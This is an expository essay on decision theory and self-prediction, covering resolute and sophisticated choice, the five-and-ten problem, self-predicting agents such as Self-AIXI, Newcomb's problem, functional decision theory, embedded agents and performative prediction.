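The resolute agent gets the best result, but next week it has to turn down $100 in favor of something it then values at 99.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences seems to defy the notion of a preference, and that an agent who cares about keeping to its plans should count keeping or breaking them as part of the outcomes. Suppose breaking the plan would bother the agent as much as losing $1. Taking the money would then be worth 99 to it, so it would wait. But a sophisticated agent with the same dislike of breaking plans would predict that it would wait, so it wouldn't pay the $3 either.

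Defenders of resolute choice mostly have a different kind of case in mind, where the agent's tastes stay the same but its preferences violate independence. For example, the risk-weighted agent from Allais's lottery prefers the sure million beforehand. If it then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, it values the 10 in 11 chance of five million at 1.65 and the sure million at 1, so it switches to the gamble. A resolute agent keeps to the sure million. The case for resolution is stronger here than with the $100, because the agent has only received information that its plan allowed for.

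Still, an agent can't make itself resolute by assuming that it is. Whether it will keep to a plan depends on how it works, and it needs to predict this correctly. An agent that will wait should predict that it will, and save the $3. The sophisticated method therefore works for a resolute agent too, as long as the prediction is right. People don't seem to use this method much. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive.

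### Planning around one's own failings

Sophisticated choice looks less attractive when the agent predicts its own bad behavior. Suppose a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job (worth 10, say). If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job (5). If she agrees and doesn't write them, the student will get no job (0). She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely put them off until it was too late.

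Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case well known in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Goldman. Actualists hold that the professor should decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

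The best argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice leads to the worst result. The professor agrees, writes nothing, and the student gets 0 instead of 5. Possibilism implies that the professor should agree however terrible the consequences of the missing comments would be. Possibilism also looks odd when nobody else is involved. Someone who is afraid of flying and would refuse to board the plane seems foolish to buy a ticket.

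Possibilists answer that nothing prevents the professor from writing the comments. If her own predictable laziness could cancel her duty to help, the least reliable people would have the fewest duties. Possibilists can also accept that she has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the comments, but still hold that her unconditional duty is to agree and write them. A friend who knows her well should advise her to decline, but the philosopher Fred Feldman argues that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell the child to turn right, even though that is what the child should do.

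Simple versions of actualism also seem to give the professor two duties that she can't fulfil together, since declining is better than agreeing (5 to 0), but agreeing and writing the comments is better than declining (10 to 5). Goldman's later account responds by restricting what counts as an ability. On this account, the professor is now able to do something on Friday only if she would do it on Friday if she wanted to now. If nothing she could intend today would get the comments written, then agreeing and writing them isn't something she can choose today.

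This seems the right way to count options when choosing between them. Until Friday, the professor has to forecast Friday's choice. If she agreed because the best rollout contains finished comments, she would repeat the mistake of picking the option with the best single future. Possibilists may be right about whether to blame her, but even they accept that, given the forecast, she should decline. She should also look for options that would change the forecast, such as asking a colleague to chase her on Thursday. If the forecast is only a probability, agreeing is worth 10 times the chance that she will write the comments, so she should agree if that chance is above one half.

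### The choice being made now

An agent's current choice is harder for it to forecast, because it is still deciding what to choose. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977 and Isaac Levi from 1989 argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that an agent deciding between options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

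Spohn's argument for the strong thesis, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, starts from the premise that an agent's probabilities determine how it bets. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.45 will pay up to 45% of the prize, whatever its size, for a ticket that wins if the event happens. It will pay up to $90 for a ticket with a $200 prize and up to $45 for one with a $100 prize.

The next premise is that a bet on one's own action changes what the action is worth. If the agent buys a ticket that pays out when it takes option A, the net gain (the prize minus the price) adds to the utility of A. Rabinowicz points out that the argument also needs the unstated premise that the agent is certain it will take whichever option is then best.

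Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 8. A ticket on A costs 1 and pays 3. If the agent buys it and takes A, it ends up with 5 + 2 = 7, which is less than the 8 it can get from B without a ticket, so it refuses. Another ticket on A costs 10 and pays 14, and the agent accepts this one because buying it and taking A gives 5 + 4 = 9. The probability of A would have to be at most 1/3 to explain the refusal and at least 5/7 to explain the purchase. No probability can explain both, so by the first premise the agent has no probability for A.

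The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful when the bet is about the agent's own act. James Joyce objected in 2002 that the argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Offering the agent a ticket changes the belief that the offer is supposed to measure. Before any offer, the agent may be almost certain that it will take B, and after buying the second ticket, it will be almost certain that it will take A. This change doesn't show that the agent had no degree of belief about its act before the offer. Rabinowicz likewise suggests that the link between probabilities and betting may be looser than the argument requires.

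He also describes a difficulty for the strong thesis without appealing to betting. Even Levi allows an agent to assign probabilities to its future choices. On Monday the professor may have good evidence that there is a 30% chance she will write the comments on Friday. On Friday she still has the evidence and remembers how she used it, yet the strong thesis requires her to assign no probability to writing them. One possible reply is that she keeps the forecast as an observer of herself but sets it aside when deciding.

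In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replies that he and Spohn claimed only that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, not that they must be contradictory. This is right for the comparison itself. The walker deciding about the umbrella compares 5 with 4, and the result is the same whether the walker is 90% or 10% likely to take it. An agent that simulates each option in turn doesn't need to know how likely it is to choose that option.

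Yet the probabilities can be useful for other decisions. While the walker is still undecided, a friend may ask whether the umbrella will be free to borrow. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many roles for such probabilities. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to transparency, which is roughly the idea that I answer whether I will do A by considering whether to do A, without consulting evidence about myself. This describes the end of deliberation well, but it is less convincing for someone who has just begun a long decision and knows how similar ones have turned out.

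An agent's other beliefs can also determine the probability it assigns to its own choice. Suppose a friend guesses "umbrella" on 80% of the days when the walker takes one and on 30% of the other days. The walker takes one on 64% of the days when the friend guesses "umbrella" and on 16% of the other days. If the walker applies all four figures to today, they imply a 0.4 probability of taking the umbrella. Spohn and Levi could reject the last two figures, since the walker doesn't need them to choose, but they would then be asking the walker to ignore good evidence.

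Joyce adds that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling. Deciding on A involves coming to believe that one will do A, and this belief helps bring A about. Joyce agrees with Levi that the belief plays no part in justifying A, but he thinks no one could reach a decision without it.

The weak thesis has more support than the strong one, at least for agents that value options by conditional probabilities. The usual definition of the probability of an outcome o given an action a is

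$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

which has no value if P(a) is 0. An agent that uses this definition and is certain it won't take an option therefore has no way to say what the option would lead to.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

A hypothetical device has a red lamp and a green lamp. It reads a prediction of which lamp it will light, then lights the other one. Any prediction it reads will be wrong, although its behavior is completely determined and an observer who keeps their prediction private can easily get it right.

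Announcing a probability instead of a definite outcome sometimes makes a correct prediction possible. If the device reads an announced probability p that it will light the red lamp, and then lights it with probability 1 − p, an announcement of one half is correct. But if the device lights the green lamp whenever p is at least one half, and the red lamp otherwise, every announcement is wrong.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping a prediction secret doesn't prevent someone from defying it. A person determined to defy the predictor, using the same data and laws, can work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that human behavior is essentially unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that he had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the defier's reasoning, which includes the predictor's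 own calculation. The defier has to work through the predictor's calculation and then act against it. Each therefore needs more time than the other, so they can't both have enough time to finish. If the defier runs out of time first, the predictor may well succeed.

An agent that has to finish simulating its own program before it acts will never act, because the simulated copy must simulate a copy of its own, and so on. If the program finished in T steps, the simulation would take at least T steps and acting would take one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. The agent can avoid this by replacing the inner copy with a program that needs less computation, such as a search that looks less far ahead, but then it is predicting a different agent.

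No program can always halt and correctly predict every agent's action from the agent's code. If one could, we could write an agent that runs this program on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, which is a contradiction. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that such diagonal arguments would normally prevent algorithms from predicting their own behavior. Even so, many particular agents are easy to predict.

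### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can sometimes learn what a program does by proving statements about its code instead of running it. This avoids the endless simulation but leads to a different failure, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in their 2019 work on embedded agency.

An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note from a table. It knows its own program and how its surroundings work. The program spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if this program takes the $5 note, it gets x, and if it takes the $10 note, it gets y". It takes the $5 note if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and the $10 note otherwise.

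The 10 is worth more, so this looks safe. But let S be the statement "if this program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
2. The program then finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The second half is true as well. In standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the 10.
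5. So if S has a short enough proof, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out these five steps. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. A similar result holds for proofs of limited length, so if the search is long enough, the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, including "if I take the 10, I get 0". But that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, so it can't help the agent decide whether to take it. The same agent could also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10", which is true for the reason we would expect. As with conditional probability, an agent that is certain it won't take an option can't learn anything reliable by supposing that it does.

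One remedy is to have the agent first search for a proof that it won't take some option, and take that option at once if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because finding one would make its conclusion false. The argument above then fails at step 2, provided that this first search is much longer than the second. A proof of S no longer guarantees that the agent takes the 5, because no short proof can show that the first search will find nothing.

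Another remedy is for the agent to choose at random once in a while. Every option then has a positive probability, and the agent can't prove that it won't take the 10. It will occasionally take the 5 by chance, which does little harm here, but random choices are a poor idea when one of the options is fatal.

### Agents that learn what they will do

An agent can also avoid both proofs and perfect self-simulation by treating its own behavior as something to learn from experience. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, written ξ. It also keeps a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following:

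$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here h is the history so far, and w(π | h) is the weight of policy π. After each action, policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The agent then chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where Q is the expected discounted reward of taking action a now and afterwards behaving as ζ predicts.

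AIXI assumes that it will choose perfectly at every later step, and has to work out all those choices. Self-AIXI predicts its later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, and maximizes only over its current action. A practical version could therefore estimate each option with rollouts in which ζ supplies the later actions, instead of searching a tree. The optimizer's curse would also arise only once per decision, because the rollouts involve no maximization.

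However, the agent's first estimates may be poor because they include its own predicted mistakes. It improves because each choice is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the one ζ predicted, and the agent then updates ζ towards the better choice. Catt and colleagues compared an approximation of Self-AIXI with a similar approximation of AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

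The paper also proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, under two assumptions about the agent's view of itself. The first is that the mixture ζ includes the policy the agent is following. The second is, roughly, that the agent's shortfall from perfect play is not much greater after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. The paper conjectures that the second assumption holds apart from some exotic exceptions.

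A more diligent version of Professor Procrastinate shows how it can fail. Suppose she receives one request a week and chooses as Self-AIXI does. She thinks there is only a 30% chance that she would write the comments if she agreed, so she values agreeing at 3 and declining at 5, and she declines. In fact, if she had a paper on her desk, she would write the comments, because she values writing them at 10 and not writing them at 0. But she never agrees, so her observations may never correct her 30% estimate. She could go on declining forever, whereas AIXI would agree and write the comments every week. So the exceptions may not be very exotic, at least for an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs about itself.

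Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this assumption by making the agent sometimes choose at random. If the professor chooses at random 10% of the time, she will agree to about one request in 20 even while she prefers to decline. When she agrees, she will write the comments 95% of the time, and once her forecast of doing so rises above one half, she will start to prefer agreeing. Because she never stops choosing at random, she averages about 9.3 per request instead of 10.

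With this change, Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin depends on how often it explores. The proof relies on every short sequence of actions now having some chance of occurring, so a self-model that is accurate about what the agent does must also become accurate about what it would do. But that chance can be tiny. If the agent has two actions and chooses randomly on one step in 1,000, it takes a particular pair of disfavored actions in succession only about once in four million attempts. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the learning takes.

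"Best possible" here also means the best the agent can still achieve from its present situation. An agent that has explored its way into an inescapable trap easily meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

Kim and Lee apply the same method to a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, given how it behaves, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. This works if AIQI learns from its own experience. If it learns from a record of another policy, it may learn the total reward that follows each action under that policy and choose badly. AIXI can learn to act well from such a record whenever any agent could.

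The other assumption, that ζ includes the agent's own policy, is hard to meet. Adding the policy to the mixture changes ζ and therefore what the agent does, so the added policy is no longer the agent's own. Wyeth and colleagues were the first to construct a suitable set of policies. They use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult it, and that randomises where any fixed answer would be contradictory. The set contains every computable policy and a version of Self-AIXI that randomises when its options are tied. They did not show that the assumption about avoided actions holds, so their result complements Kim and Lee's.

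Wyeth and colleagues also found an ambiguity in how Self-AIXI values an option. Suppose the professor gives a weight of 0.4 to being diligent, in which case she agrees to 90% of requests and always writes the comments. She gives 0.6 to being lazy, in which case she agrees to 10% and never writes them. With these weights, agreeing is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and declining is worth 5, so she should decline. But a diligent person is more likely to agree. If she updates her weights on the supposition that she agrees, the weight on diligence rises to 0.36/0.42 ≈ 0.86. Agreeing is then worth 8.6, so she should agree.

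One equation in the original paper uses the old weights, although Wyeth and colleagues think the updated ones were probably intended. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts the agent and its surroundings into a single mixture, so that the agent's own actions also become evidence about its surroundings. Whether the professor may treat her agreement as evidence that she is diligent depends on what she should hold fixed when she supposes that she agrees. Newcomb's problem raises the same question.

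## What to hold fixed when supposing that an option is taken

To simulate an option, an agent has to suppose that it takes that option, and it has to decide which other facts should change with the supposition. Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability if the agent takes option a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to understand this "if". Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

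$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Causal decision theory uses the probability the outcome would have if something intervened to bring the act about:

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* describes the operation in steps. The agent sets the act to a, recalculates everything the act influences, and leaves the probabilities of everything else unchanged.

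An agent can estimate both the evidential and the causal value of an option a with a simulator that includes a rough model of the agent itself. For the evidential value, it lets the simulated agent choose freely and averages the utility of only the rollouts in which the choice was a. For the causal value, it pauses each rollout at the moment of choice, replaces the choice with a, continues the rollout, and averages the utility of all the rollouts. Past events that make the agent more likely to choose a are more common in the rollouts that the evidential method keeps, but the causal method keeps every rollout and so doesn't change how common those events are.

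Professor Procrastinate could value agreeing to comment on a paper in either of these two ways. If she keeps only the rollouts in which she agrees, she is diligent in most of them, so she decides to agree. If she instead changes her answer to "yes" in every rollout, she is diligent no more often than before, so she declines.

In most decisions the two methods give the same result, because the act provides no evidence about anything it doesn't influence. But the evidential method can take much more computation. If the simulated agent picks an option in one rollout in 1,000, the agent must run about a million rollouts to keep 1,000 in which that option is picked.

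### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case where the methods disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. We can treat dollars as utilities.

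Suppose the simulated agent takes one box in half of 1,000 rollouts. Typical results are:

| Simulated choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 495 | 5 |
| Both boxes | 5 | 495 |

The evidential method averages each row separately. One box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The causal method overwrites the choice in all 1,000 rollouts. The opaque box is full in 500 of them, so one box is worth $500,000 and both boxes $501,000. If the simulated agent took one box in only 10% of rollouts, the opaque box would be full in about 108 of them, and the causal values would be $108,000 and $109,000. Under this method, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more however often the opaque box is full.

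The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever they saw. Barnett quotes a version by Howard Sobel in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. If the psychologist expected you to refuse, they paid a million into your account the Friday before, so refusing now will not change your balance.

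However, similar reasoning can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who concludes that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the effect of studying on whether he passes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accordingly requires the states in such an argument to be independent of the acts. A one-boxer can say that the contents of the opaque box are not independent of the choice either, since the two are strongly correlated. A two-boxer will answer that studying changes the student's chance of passing, but taking one box doesn't put money in the opaque box. The argument for two boxes is therefore sound if causal independence is enough, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

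One-boxers also point out that agents that take one box average $990,000, while agents that take both average $11,000. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the two-boxers never had a chance at most of that money. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) accepts that a predictor could reward any silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but argues that Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for what they will choose, however they arrive at the choice. This answers the charge of unfairness well, but it doesn't show that an agent gains anything by leaving the $1,000 behind once the boxes are in place.

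The two sides agree about what to do before the prediction. A causal agent that knew it would face the problem would expect to take both boxes and get about $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a causal theorist can call it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to actually take one. On either theory, then, someone who designs an agent before the predictor examines it should make it a one-boxer, and the dispute is about agents that nobody has prepared in this way.

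Sobel argued that even a perfect predictor wouldn't settle whether to take one box or both. The agent would then be choosing between a sure million and a sure thousand, but an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both. Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory, but he agrees in a 2015 paper that perfection should make no difference, according to the summary in PhilPapers' bibliography *Causal decision theory*. The arithmetic supports them. If the predictor is right with probability q, the evidential values are 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000 for both, so one box has the higher evidential value whenever q is above 0.5005. The causal value of taking both is $1,000 higher at every q.

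### When the act is only a symptom

The strongest objection to evidential reasoning comes from cases where the act is a symptom of something bad. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. The evidential value of smoking is then $207,000 and that of refraining is $794,000, so an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, because smoking doesn't affect whether it has the lesion.

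Ellery Eells proposed a defence of the evidential agent. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices this desire already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would provide. It should therefore start every rollout with an agent that has the same desire. Among those simulated agents, the ones that smoke have the lesion no more often than the ones that refrain, so the evidential method also recommends smoking. The defence works only if the agent knows its own desires well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same reasoning can lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to take only one.

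### Two copies of one program

The same question arises in the prisoner's dilemma when both players run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes two deterministic agents that each choose once, without communicating, knowing that they are identical. The table shows the payoff to one of them.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
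|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The other copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential agent that is sure the choices will match compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

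Those who favor defecting argue that the copies are in separate rooms, so cooperating is a sign that the other copy will cooperate but doesn't cause it to. Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal agent bases its decision on outcomes that cannot occur. One program given the same input can't cooperate in one room and defect in the other.

A deterministic program has only one possible output. If it cooperates, a future in which both copies defect is as impossible as one in which only one of them does. Comparing the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection therefore also involves an impossible outcome. To defend cooperation, we need a reason to think that when we suppose the program gives a different output, we should change both copies together.

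The evidential case for cooperating doesn't require the two agents to be exact copies. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 0.75. If the other agent makes the same choice 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

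### Changing the program's output

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, gives a reason for changing both copies. The agent supposes that the mathematical function it computes has a different output, and it changes everything that depends on that output. Their comparison is with calculators. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both display 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the world and neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, painting one green wouldn't change the other. The agent chooses the a that maximises

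$$V_{\text{functional}}(a) = \sum_o P\big(o \mid do(\text{the program's output} = a)\big)\,U(o)$$

In a simulator, the agent overwrites its program's output everywhere the program runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction then changes with the choice, except when the predictor errs, which happens 1% of the time. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies' choices change together, so the agent cooperates. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on the program's output, so the agent smokes.

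Functional theory also differs from both standard theories in a case by Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can predict with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent won't pay, because it is already safe. An evidential agent won't pay either, because it already knows it has been rescued, so paying would give it no new evidence about that. The driver will therefore probably leave either agent behind. Before the driver decides, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990, and the expected value of being one that doesn't pay is −$990,000.

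An agent can get a better result by evaluating whole policies before it learns which situation it is in. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice decides, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low, but Bob takes her silence as proof of a high card and she loses $1, so her average loss is $0.50. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she always loses $0.25. Never showing a card is the better policy, even though showing a low card would save her $0.25 once she has seen it.

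An agent that follows the best policy therefore sometimes accepts a loss it could avoid, like a resolute agent that turns down $100 to keep to its plan. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, it should leave the $1,000, because agents inclined to take both boxes will rarely see the million. Barnett also favours policies, in a version that keeps the causal notion of dependence but makes the agent ignore some of what it has observed. He argues that this is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. It is hard to see what else would let the hitchhiker give one. But as *Embedded Agency* points out, choosing a complete policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that may arise.

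The main difficulty is that there is no agreed account of what would follow if a deterministic program gave a different output. If the program in fact cooperates, the statement that it defects is mathematically false, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,000. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so logic can't pick out one particular future in which the program defects. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their theory's main drawback, and also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of someone who says that encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). The claim would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. People can make sensible judgments of this kind, but an agent needs a rule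 for making them.

Soares and Fallenstein examine two candidates. One is a graph that contains a node for the program's output, with arrows to everything the output affects. To draw it, the agent would have to recognise its own program even when it is disguised or written in another language. The agent would also need to know how a change in its output affects programs that merely resemble its own, or that predict it from an imperfect model. Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their formula that the agent already has such a graph.

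The other candidate goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that some option leads to it. It takes the first option it finds a proof for. In the dilemma between copies, it finds no proof that either option leads to a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. But the method needs an uncomputable device to determine when no proof exists, and it can fail when outcomes depend on chance.

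The method can also give bad advice about other programs. Suppose a program always chooses Low, and would get 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. There is a proof that the program never chooses Medium, so "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3" counts as true. If the method checks Medium before High, it will recommend Medium. The same quirk of logic causes the five-and-ten problem, although Soares and Fallenstein explain that the method avoids that problem when it evaluates its own program.

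### Agents that include themselves in the world

Meulemans and colleagues avoid impossible suppositions by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about universes. A universe, in their sense, is a complete description of how the agent and its surroundings behave together, including any other agents. If w(λ | h) is the weight of universe λ after history h, then supposing action a changes the weight to

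$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is its average probability across all the universes, by weight. Universes in which the agent was likely to take the action gain weight, and the agent predicts the consequences with the new weights. This is evidential reasoning. The agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although each universe already contains a rule for how the agent behaves.

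Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential method partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They argue that an agent has good reason to expect others to resemble it, since agents may share an origin or arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will also give extra weight to universes with similar agents, because the description of a universe containing two copies of one program is roughly half as long as that of a universe containing two different programs of similar complexity.

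They illustrate this with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool of policies. If m is the probability that a policy from the pool would have produced the play so far, the probability of a copy becomes

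$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

When the two agents make the same move, the agent's credence β that the other is a copy of it rises, because a copy always matches and an independent policy matches only by luck. As far as the agent can tell, cooperating raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by β. The other agent's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, and defecting gains it 1 whatever the other does, so the agent cooperates once β is above one half.

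Suppose α is 0.1, and half the pool by weight defects in the first round, half of those defect again in the second, and so on for the first few rounds. Both agents start by defecting. After three rounds, m is 1/8 and β is 0.47, so they defect again. After four, m is 1/16 and β is 0.64, so in the fifth round cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. They cooperate from then on. A causal agent with the same beliefs would never start cooperating, because it wouldn't treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

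The result depends on the starting beliefs. If a fifth of the pool never stops defecting against a defector, m can't fall below 0.2 while both agents defect, and β can't rise above about 0.36. The agents then defect forever, even though they are exact copies. With that pool, they would cooperate only if α were above 1/6.

Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium for such agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. An embedded equilibrium drops the assumption that the others would keep theirs. It starts from a set of universes that are possible given how the agents are related, and a probability distribution q, which all the agents know, over this set. The set must include the universe that their actual policies produce. When an agent considers an action that it sometimes takes, it uses the actual probabilities of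 what follows. When it considers an action that it never takes, it uses the conditional probabilities from q. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is the best available by this calculation.

If q allows only universes where both agents' choices match, an agent that considers defecting in a single round of the dilemma concludes that the other would defect too, which would leave it with 1 instead of the 2 it gets when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defects while the other still cooperates gets 3. More generally, if q gives the other agent a probability s of defecting when this one does, defecting has an expected payoff of 3 − 2s, so cooperation is stable whenever s is at least one half.

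This definition is more precise than asking what a program would do if it did something else, but much of the difficulty remains in specifying q. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that q may reflect facts such as genetic kinship or a designer's decision to have a program play against itself. When two agents merely think alike, no such fact obviously sets s, which determines whether they should cooperate.

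If each agent relies on its own beliefs instead of a shared q, the equilibrium condition may exclude almost no policies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also uncertain about their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It then never departs from them, so it never finds out that it was wrong. An embedded agent can thus be trapped by false beliefs about what an act would reveal, in addition to the false beliefs about an act's effects that can trap a causal agent.

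## Predicting others who are predicting you

Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a fraction p of voters will support a candidate, and some voters like to back a winner. If publishing the forecast changes the candidate's support to 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.5 leads to support of 0.55, a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.7, and a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.6. The newspaper can find this last number by solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so its forecast can be right even though voters react to it. When a simulator models people who respond to predictions about themselves, it likewise needs a prediction that is still correct after they respond.

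### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such solutions were not available, because any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). But in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast.

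Let R(p) be the outcome that a forecast of p leads to, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, so R(0) − 0 is at least zero. A forecast of 1 can't be too low, so R(1) − 1 is at most zero. If R is continuous, the difference R(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p, and a forecast of that p is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

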